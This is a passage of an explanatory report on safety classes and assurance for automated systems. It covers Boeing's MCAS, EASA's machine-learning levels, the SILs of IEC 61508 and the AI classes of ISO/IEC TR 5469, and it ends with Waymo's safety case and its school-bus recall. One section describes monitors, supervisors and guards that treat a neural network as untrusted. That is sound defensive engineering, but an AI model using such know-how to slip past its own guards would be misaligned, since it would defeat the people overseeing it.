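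Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by making the tail move, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, that fault also set off a warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of these.

There were signs that the assumption was unreliable. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, a result he considered catastrophic. The committee contrasted this with official guidance that assumed a response within four seconds.

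The assumption that pilots would respond correctly had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. But a function whose failure kills everyone on board unless the pilots respond correctly needs strong evidence that they nearly always will.

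In its 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the "major" classification did not require Boeing to carry out the more rigorous failure analyses used for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. One of these, fault tree analysis, starts from the dangerous event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A fault tree analysis of MCAS would have very quickly shown its reliance on a single sensor. The committee concluded that this reliance was deemed acceptable and met the certification requirements because of the mistaken assumptions about pilots.

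A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled that design out. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and no such failure may be catastrophic. The "major" classification also allowed a failure rate 10,000 times higher than "catastrophic" would have.

A higher software level alone would probably have made little difference. Bloomfield and Rushby list MCAS among "system failures", in which components can meet their requirements and still combine to cause a disaster. More reviewers and more thorough tests would have checked that the code met its requirements, but those requirements specified relying on one sensor. The class mattered most for the limit it would have placed on the design.

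The class also affected how closely people outside Boeing examined MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and stay off if they disagreed substantially. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the tail further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required new pilot training, including time in a simulator.

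Changing the method took longer. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might set off when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond. In December 2020, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, which the FAA did in its 2024 guidance. The guidance is voluntary, since a manufacturer may propose another way of meeting the regulations. It accompanies a new rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardises the criteria for assessing systems across the aircraft. Much of that rule comes from advisory work that began well before the crashes. Documentation will make a doubtful assumption about pilots easier for a reviewer to find, but somebody still has to test it.

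### Components that learn

Machine learning creates a different problem for DO-178C because the standard's measures can be easy to satisfy yet provide almost no information. The neural networks that Katz and colleagues verified for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system run on a short piece of code that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. A single simulated encounter would execute every statement and, with 300 nodes, almost certainly exercise both outcomes of each decision, which would give the program level A coverage. The network's advice depends on its thousands of weights, and no engineer can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

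The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed its own classes for such systems. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper, it sorts applications by how people and the AI share the work:

- Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by highlighting other aircraft on a display or suggesting a route.
- Level 2 systems work with a person as a team and can take some decisions and actions under that person's oversight.
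- Level 3 systems are more autonomous, with little or no human oversight of individual decisions. The paper does not yet give guidance for them.

EASA uses both these levels and the hazard classes to decide what evidence a developer needs, because systems at the same level can pose different dangers. A system that suggests a route and one that warns of a stall might both be level 1, but a mistake by the second could be much more dangerous.

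EASA asks for "learning assurance" where code coverage no longer helps. The developer first defines the component's operational design domain. For a network that finds runways in camera images, this might cover distance, light, weather and runway markings. The developer must then show that the data represent those conditions, and must keep the final test data separate from the training data. After training, engineers check how well the network performs on new images and whether small changes to an image alter its output. They also check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

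Covering the conditions is much harder than covering lines of code. If ten features of a landing each have five possible ranges, there are $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly 10 million, and the runway network could still fail on an eleventh feature that nobody listed. Statistical testing is limited here too, because a million randomly chosen images without an error would only support an error rate below about three in a million, at 95% confidence.

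Because of this limit, EASA says in its concept paper that it does not expect to accept machine learning in software at levels A or B for the time being. This seems the right response to the evidence. It also means that aviation has so far used its assurance levels to keep learned components out of the most critical roles, and has not shown how to make them safe enough for those roles.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to do for learned components what DO-178C does for conventional software, with objectives for data, training and verification. It concentrates on models that stop learning before they enter service. The standard was still a draft in November 2025, when EASA opened a consultation, which ran until February 2026,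 on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. These proposals were not binding.

EASA's levels also depend on an assumption like the one behind MCAS. The pilot makes the final decision when using a level 1 assistant, but this protects against errors only if the pilot has the time and information to notice a bad suggestion. EASA's paper includes objectives for explaining the AI's output and for how people work with the AI. To justify a lower hazard class because the pilot has the final say, a developer would need to test pilots with a faulty assistant and all the alarms that could accompany the fault.

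## The ISO/IEC classes for AI in safety functions

A safety function keeps equipment safe in a particular dangerous event, for example by cutting power to a robot when somebody walks up to it. In factories and power stations, engineers set limits on how often each safety function may fail. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, divides these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that adds a classification for safety functions involving AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged.

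### Levels with numbers attached

Engineers start by assessing the hazards of the equipment and its ordinary controls. If a risk is too high, they specify a safety function to reduce it, and the function's safety integrity level (SIL) sets a target for how often it may fail dangerously. The targets use one scale for functions needed at most once a year and another for functions needed more often or continuously.

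| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The hourly figures are 10,000 times smaller because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. If workers approach a robot several times an hour and its stop function has SIL 2, the function may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, or about 114 years. A company with 1,000 such robots running day and night could still have almost nine of these failures a year.

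Engineers can check whether hardware meets such a target by combining the known failure rates of parts such as relays and sensors. They cannot do this for software because its faults are all systematic. Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that they instead use the SIL to decide how strictly to develop the software. SIL 1 requires sound basic practice, including documented decisions, thorough testing and independent assessment, and each higher level adds to this.

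A SIL label means different things for hardware and software. *Concepts and Requirements*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, presents the SIL bands as measures of random hardware failures. According to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed with methods considered suitable for a SIL 3 function.

### Mistaking a level for a measurement

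Bishop (2005) recounts in *SILs and Software* that Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced safety integrity levels, originally without failure rates, because engineers thought they could not treat software mistakes as probabilities. IEC 61508 later added failure rates, and many people took this to mean that software developed with the recommended methods would meet them. Bishop says there is no technical basis for this link. Redmill makes the same criticism and adds that even if a process achieved the target in a particular case, nobody could prove it.

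Bishop used a simple model to show how demanding the targets are. Suppose a fault makes a program fail at a rate of $r$ per hour, and testers run the program for $T$ hours and correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The fault survives the test with probability $e^{-rT}$, so on average it adds $re^{-rT}$ to the later failure rate. This is small if $r$ is high, because testers will probably find the fault, and also if $r$ is low, because the fault rarely matters. The worst case is $r = 1/T$. A program that had $N$ faults when the test began therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

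$$\lambda = \frac{N}{eT},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. With 10,000 hours of testing, the SIL 1 limit of $10^{-5}$ failures an hour requires $N$ to be no more than 0.27. This is an average, so the developers would need to be at least 73% sure that the program had no dangerous faults to begin with. For SIL 4 they would need to be 99.97% sure.

Bishop then applied the model to a real program of 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a SIL 1-compliant process. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when final testing began. After 1,060 hours of that testing, the model gave a worst-case average of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000.

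The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably too pessimistic. But even Bishop's most generous estimate, which he called unjustified, was only 14,000 hours. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other measures limited the harm from a software failure. A 10,000-line program developed by the same process could also truthfully be labelled "SIL 1 software", and Bishop calculated that it would probably have met the SIL 1 target, since shorter programs tend to contain fewer faults.

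The levels still have some use. In Bishop's model, each level requires ten times fewer dangerous faults than the one below, which he accepts as some justification for stricter methods. But it is a mistake to treat a level's target as a result that has been achieved.

### Usage levels and technology classes

AI makes it harder to choose the methods as well as to measure the result. When ISO and IEC published TR 5469, mature safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. The report offers an example of how to classify AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function:

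- **A1:** The AI is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically, such as when to stop a robot.
- **A2:** The AI is part of the safety system but cannot make such decisions. For example, it might check the robot's sensors for faults.
- **B1:** Engineers use AI only to develop the safety system, but the function they develop with it can make automatic decisions. An AI tool might write some of the code that stops the robot.
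- **B2:** Engineers use AI only during development, and the function cannot make automatic decisions.
- **C:** The AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the robot needs an emergency stop.
- **D:** The AI cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it and controlled its behaviour.

The SIL reflects how bad a failure would be, but these levels do not. An A1 network might prevent either bruises or deaths.

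The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. They can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently.

A simple formula whose parameters engineers chose can be class I. A model that learned its parameters from data can also be class I if engineers can analyse and verify those parameters. The parameters of neural networks are often too complex to analyse and verify, and TR 5469 more often puts deep learning models in class II or III. Parts of the same component can be in different classes. For example, a network's arithmetic may run on an ordinary software library that engineers can review as class I, even if nobody can review the trained model that way.

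Together, the usage level and the class determine what engineers should do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | When the AI may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing standards and add requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate set of methods known | Only during development |
| D | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards | Also during operation |

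Even a class III system is acceptable at level D because the safety function does not depend on it. The restriction on learning exists because a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. It might also learn so much from common situations that it handles rare, dangerous ones worse than before.

For class II, engineers consider three stages: collecting data, learning from the data, and producing outputs. At each stage they decide which properties the AI needs, how to check them, and what result is good enough. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, include among the choices in checking a network how to define a correct output, which inputs to evaluate, and whether to score single images or whole sequences. The last choice could matter a great deal for the robot, because a network that detects a worker in 990 of 1,000 images scores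 99% even if the ten it misses are the last ten before she reaches the robot.

The boundary between classes II and III is much less clear than it looks in the table. To put a network in class II, an assessor has to judge that the additional methods will reduce the risk enough, which is most of what an assurance argument is supposed to establish. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same network. A network could also move from class III to class II without changing, if researchers found a better way to check it.

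### A robot that stops for people

Suppose a packing robot works in an open area that workers approach ten times an hour, and its maker decides that the stop function needs SIL 2. A neural network analyses a camera image and cuts the power when it detects somebody nearby. Since nothing else would stop the robot, the network is at level A1.

The maker can use familiar methods to show that the camera, computer and power switch rarely break. It is harder to show that the network rarely misses a worker. Workers approach ten million times in a million hours, so even if the network could use the entire SIL 2 allowance, it could miss only one approach in ten million. The maker would need about 30 million approaches without a miss to show this miss rate with 95% confidence, according to the failure-free testing formula from flight software. These approaches would have to resemble real use, with workers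 who crouch, carry boxes or wear overalls the same colour as the floor.

For networks that detect people, TR 5469 recommends a large test database whose size and coverage follow from the target failure rate. Repeated tests on site are better for checking the stopping function, such as whether the robot always stops quickly enough after it receives the signal. An assessor might accept fewer than 30 million approaches, since IEC 61508 does not require engineers to measure a software failure rate. The maker would then have to explain why its other evidence compensates for the smaller number. If no known set of methods can compensate for it, the network is class III, and the table lists no way to use it at level A1.

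In another design, the maker surrounds the robot with a light curtain, a set of light beams. When anyone breaks a beam, a conventional circuit cuts the robot's power. The network now only slows the robot when somebody comes close. This moves the network to level C, because it adds protection and the risk is acceptable even if the network fails.

The maker now has to prove that the curtain meets the SIL 2 target, which engineers can establish from its hardware failure rates and standard development methods. The curtain must also be far enough from the robot for the robot to stop before a worker reaches it. If the robot takes half a second to stop, a worker walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain has to be farther away than that. Nobody should be able to reach around it. Finally, the maker must show that the network cannot disable the curtain or restart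 the robot, perhaps by giving the network a connection that can only reduce the robot's speed.

The network still needs requirements suited to level C, and it must not learn while the robot is in use. But the maker no longer has to prove that the network almost never misses a person. A worker can also rely on the curtain to cut the robot's power if she breaks a beam, with a stated limit on how often this may fail.

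The network could return to level A1 without anyone changing its code. For example, it might slow the robot and sound warnings so effectively that workers rarely break a beam. The maker might then argue that the curtain needs only SIL 1 because people so rarely depend on it. But the maker would then be relying on the network, and its failure would make the risk unacceptable, so the network would no longer belong at level C.

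The curtain also detects people only as they cross it, so it would not stop a colleague from restarting the robot while a worker is standing inside. If the maker relied on the camera to prevent this, a safety function would again depend on the network alone, even though the same network was only extra protection against people walking in. The maker could instead require somebody to check that the area is empty and then press a reset button outside it. The usage level therefore has to be decided separately for each hazard.

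### Back-up, supervision and redundancy

TR 5469 describes three architectures for limiting the damage when an AI component fails, and engineers may combine them. It states that a robust architecture is preferable to improving the AI alone.

In the back-up architecture, a monitor watches the AI and switches to a simpler, conventional function when something looks wrong. The back-up might be another controller, or it might just turn the power off. A monitor can check whether the inputs differ from the training data, whether the outputs stay within known limits, or how confident the network is. Confidence alone is a poor warning sign, because a network can report high confidence when it is wrong. The monitor also has to react early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

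With supervision, the AI stays in control but a conventional component restricts what it can do. Suppose a warehouse robot must not leave a marked zone. If it brakes at $a$ metres per second squared and is $d$ metres from the edge, it can stop in time only if its speed is at most

$$v = \sqrt{2ad}.$$

With $a = 2$, this allows 2 metres a second at a distance of 1 metre, but only 1 metre a second at 25 centimetres. The AI may choose any speed below the limit, and as with the greenhouse's output judge, nobody needs to know how it chose. A fixed limit would be simpler but much worse, because a limit low enough to keep the robot from crossing the edge would also slow it everywhere else. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the AI just copies the limiter and loses its value.

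A person can also supervise the AI, but this may create new risks. In the report's example, a driver who does not realise there is black ice on the road cannot see why an automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

In the redundancy architecture, several AI components do the same job and the system combines their answers, for instance by a vote. In their slides on a draft of the report, Egawa and Mariani present this as the option for cases where engineers have neither a back-up nor known limits. Engineers can make the components less likely to fail together by varying the teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors or types of AI.

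Redundancy is the weakest basis for a failure rate, because networks can share mistakes, as separately written programs do. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that such components fail independently. If three teams trained their networks on workers in bright vests, all three networks might miss a visitor in a dark coat.

### Guarding AI or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands a large neural network well enough to provide strong assurance for it. They think engineers should therefore treat the network as an untrusted part and rely instead on guards, which are simpler components around it that engineers do understand. They call this the dependability perspective.

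Guarding a system is easier than verifying it, because a guard only has to check the situations that actually occur. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the boundary.

Sometimes engineers can change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an automated shuttle bus its own track, so that it does not have to recognise other traffic. A separate track is close to inherently safe design, but it may cost much more than a camera.

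But many guards need information about their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that a guard can check a planned action against a model of its surroundings, but the check is unreliable if the model leaves something out. If the packing robot's guard uses the same camera network as the robot, and the network fails to detect a worker, the guard will approve a movement that hits her. Giving the guard its own network may help, but that network would need assurance too.

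A guard without AI can detect much less. A light curtain cannot distinguish a worker from a rolling box, so it stops the robot for both. If it stops the robot often enough, somebody may be tempted to switch it off. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations. One system runs the plant efficiently, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the second fails. AI could work in the middle layer to make emergency shutdowns rarer. This needs only modest confidence in the AI, because safety still depends on the shutdown system. All the architectures they find most credible include such a conventional back-up.

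The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is that developers can assure the AI itself by training, analysing, testing and restricting it carefully. The European aviation regulator's "learning assurance" takes this approach for less critical functions, and the proofs about the collision-avoidance networks show that engineers can establish some properties of small networks directly. A component that recognises people might also protect them earlier and less abruptly than a light curtain.

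Bloomfield and Rushby object that supporters of this view often fail to assess realistically the possible harm and the level of confidence it requires. They also doubt the quality of the training data, because developers need so much that they often use another AI system to label it. Yet they accept that both views have merit and that many systems will need some of each. In one of their designs, a simple AI component might recognise the driving conditions and select the right conventional guard. They think this task may be simple enough for developers to assure adequately.

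A year later, they took a harder line in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), calling the alignment of opaque AI systems "an intractable problem" and urging engineers to concentrate on using AI safely. But they conceded that when AI does most of a system's work, checking that work will probably require more AI. Conventional software can test whether a program written by an AI gives the right answers, but it cannot judge whether a chatbot's advice to a grieving user is harmful.

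The case for guards is strongest where people can define the danger simply and the machine can reach a safe state in time. The packing robot meets both conditions, and its light curtain is better evidence of safety than any test score for the network. Where either condition is missing, engineers have to trust the AI to some extent, so the quality of the evidence about the AI itself matters. The classification in TR 5469 allows both approaches. A maker that puts a network at level C or D relies on guards or isolation, while a maker that puts a class II network at A1 has to show that the network is trustworthy.

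### The status of TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information and contains no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. It covers only protective measures that work through safety functions, and gives no method for using AI to make a design inherently safe or to inform users.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440. They registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024, according to a standards catalogue. The German standards body DIN says Part 1 will contain requirements, which engineers are meant to use alongside existing functional safety standards. It covers the same three situations as TR 5469: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The British standards body BSI says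 it will also cover how security threats can affect safety.

TS 22440 was still in development in spring 2026. Part 3, which gives examples, was then a committee draft, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. A robot maker can already use TR 5469 to explain why it put a network at level C, but it cannot claim to comply with the report, which contains no requirements. TS 22440 will contain requirements, but they will be voluntary unless a law, contract or certification scheme makes them compulsory.

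## Driverless cars and the safety case

A driverless car in a city can't be surrounded by a light curtain, so it has to judge for itself whether the shape ahead is a child or a bin. If it stopped whenever it was unsure, it would block the road. Developers cannot prove that the car will always judge correctly, so they write safety cases that draw on hazard classes, tests and crash statistics. Waymo, an Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has described its safety case in some detail.

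### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to kill.
- **Exposure** runs from E1, for situations a car hardly ever meets, to E4, for those it meets on most journeys.
- **Controllability** runs from C1, where almost any driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not.

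The three ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the numbers gives the same result: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Losing all the brakes at speed is S3, E4 and C3, so it is ASIL D. If only the rear brakes fail, a driver has a better chance of coping, so the C3 rating becomes C2 and the level drops to ASIL C. As in aviation, engineers must work more strictly at higher levels.

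This approach suits brakes, but a car's neural network can make a dangerous mistake even when no wire has broken and no line of code is wrong. On a bright afternoon, it might mistake the side of a white lorry crossing the road for sky. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the standard deals with harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". It also assumes that engineers have fully specified what each component should do, and a trained network has no such specification.

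Salay and colleagues suggested writing partial specifications, such as that no pedestrian is over 9 feet tall. Engineers can then make the system reject any taller object that the network classifies as a pedestrian. This removes some false alarms, but it would not detect the lorry. They doubted that more training data alone could make errors rare enough for high ASILs, so they recommended redundancy or supervision, which TR 5469 later included among its architectures.

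Controllability is also a problem, because it depends on whether the people involved could react in time, and a driverless car has no driver to react. Most serious hazards therefore end up at C3, and the scale no longer distinguishes between them. The car itself might be able to swerve or brake out of danger, but *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers do not yet count this as controllability.

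### What the newer standards add

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers cases like the lorry, where a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a pale vehicle, that expose the weakness. They can then retrain the network, add radar, which does not depend on brightness, or keep the car off the road when the sun is low. They must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and set an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains.

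ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and applies this thinking to the AI components. Developers set safety requirements for the data as well as the model, argue from evidence that the trained model meets them, and keep checking once the car is in use. A month earlier, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, had criticised car standards for paying less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life of a system. They did not expect formal proofs for systems this complex, partly because developers often fine-tune a general model for a particular task, which changes its weights and makes any earlier proof about it obsolete.

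UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers what a safety case should address but sets no pass mark. According to the definitions that Favarò and colleagues quote, "acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall risk "as determined in the safety case". The developer therefore chooses the level of risk and argues that the car meets it. An assessor can challenge the reasoning but can't check it against a number in the standard.

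Limiting a car to an operational design domain shortens the safety argument. A developer who claims only that its car is safe on the surface streets of Phoenix, in dry weather and below 45 miles an hour, needs no evidence about snow. The car must still notice when it is about to leave the domain. Its sensors can measure fog fairly directly, but to stay out of a closed lane it has to recognise the cones, and the developer already struggled to defend its claim that the car recognises objects reliably.

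### Waymo's case, from claim to evidence

Waymo has published the structure of its safety case and the methods behind it, but not the full set of claims and evidence. The case covers the whole taxi service, including maintenance and the staff who assist cars remotely. It runs from the general to the particular:

1. The top claim is that the service has an "absence of unreasonable risk".
2. Waymo divides the risk into three classes of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as a malicious stranger getting into a car.
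3. Twelve acceptance criteria decide whether the risk that remains is low enough.
4. For each criterion, Waymo argues that it is reasonable and that the chosen method can show whether the service meets it.
5. The evidence comes from engineering analysis, simulation, closed tracks, public roads and the record of earlier releases.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria. They can be grouped by what Waymo checks:

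| What Waymo checks | Criteria |
|---|---|
| The car's driving against a human benchmark | Collision avoidance tests; predicted rate of collisions |
| The car's driving against targets that Waymo sets | Blocking traffic; obeying road rules; behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists; situations that could cause severe injury |
| The work of finding and reducing risks | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation; bugs rated by their worst plausible harm; risk management; monitoring of cars in service |

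In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo simulates or stages conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out of a side street. It compares its software with NIEON, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) requires the software to do at least comparably well in each group of scenarios, so a good result with cars cannot make up for a bad one with cyclists. The result still depends on a sound driver model and a good choice of scenarios, as the paper acknowledges.

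Before a release, the people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can approve the release with limits, for example by excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage or starting with part of the fleet. Favarò and colleagues explain that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one figure, so the board has to weigh the twelve results by judgement. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the teams whose methods it examines, but the reviewers Favarò and colleagues describe all work inside Waymo.

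### What the claim commits Waymo to

ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Risk Management Core* (2023) writes the claim as "Actual risk < Unreasonable risk". Somebody has to choose the value on the right before the two can be compared.

By making the claim, Waymo commits itself to searching for hazards, setting its targets before it evaluates a release, monitoring whether the cars perform as it predicted, and acting if they do not. The claim also carries legal weight, since American law defines vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk.

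Waymo does not promise a service without crashes or any particular death rate. Favarò and colleagues left targets out of their 2025 paper because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. The claim also doesn't mean that the car meets every target, since missing one seldom decides whether Waymo considers the risk unreasonable. The 2023 paper says its framework should not be read as "a stark assessment of safety guarantees". That is fair, though a passenger who hears only the top claim could easily think Waymo is promising more than it is.

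### Miles without a death

Waymo could instead try to settle the question by driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. The American road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the failure-free testing formula from flight software, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

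The test is also easy to fail by bad luck. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would fail it almost four times out of five.

Injuries are common enough to compare much sooner. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%. Waymo's cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

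Deaths were still too rare to compare the fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. The fleet had driven 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the distance in the RAND calculation. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only a rate above about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than average drivers would have, although Waymo's own researchers produced it. It is weak evidence about freeways, which the human benchmark left out. It also averages over many software versions, and a new version can behave worse than the one it replaces.

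### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. In September 2025, some Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses began setting off too early.

Waymo explained the fault to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in a filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The car was supposed to wait for a stopped school bus, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. These two sensible rules came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. A waiting car sometimes drove on because its software classed it as blocking the bus.

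The report does not link the fault to a particular claim in the safety case. But Waymo's published criteria require the company to turn road rules into testable requirements and check each release against them. The safety case presumably relied on these tests to catch any release that had become worse at obeying a rule, and they did not catch this one.

Monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events found the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix before its next regular release, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. In December the Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a formal recall. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault and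 no collisions.

The safety case had failed to prevent a fault, but its monitoring had found the fault and Waymo had issued a fix within eight weeks. However, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, which was months before the release Waymo blamed, so the recall report may not have explained every case.

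A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's scheme classes remote assistance under operational hazards, so correcting the car's driving behaviour could leave this weakness in place. As with MCAS, safety depended on a person giving the right response.

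In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported.

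Waymo also had to narrow its operational design domain that month. California barred its cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones, and Waymo suspended freeway service across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Narrowing the domain is a quick way to make a safety case true again, because Waymo does not have to show that freeway driving is safe while it works on a remedy, but passengers who had already travelled by freeway had relied on the wider claim.

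### A careful and competent driver

Six vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January, and investigators identified only one of them, Waymo's, as driverless. A car that drove only as well as the drivers around it would also have passed the bus.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Such a driver waits for the bus even if other drivers don't. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so a regulator could object to a car's behaviour before it hurt anyone.

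The United Nations and European Union rules examined in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) also take human driving as the baseline. But the review finds it unclear how the rules would deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

How much safer Waymo appears depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose careful drivers have half as many serious crashes per mile as average ones. Compared with them, Waymo's 85% reduction would become 70%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a 39% reduction, would become a 22% increase, so the data would no longer show with 95% confidence that Waymo was safer.

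NIEON is closer to the British standard because it models a driver who never looks away. Waymo used a model of an attentive driver to defend its car after a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. If that is right, the car struck her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the attentive human driving.

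But this comparison puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, presumably at the same speed. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might already have slowed down. How well the car braked doesn't settle whether it should have slowed down earlier too, and NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at those hours.

### Averages and new kinds of harm

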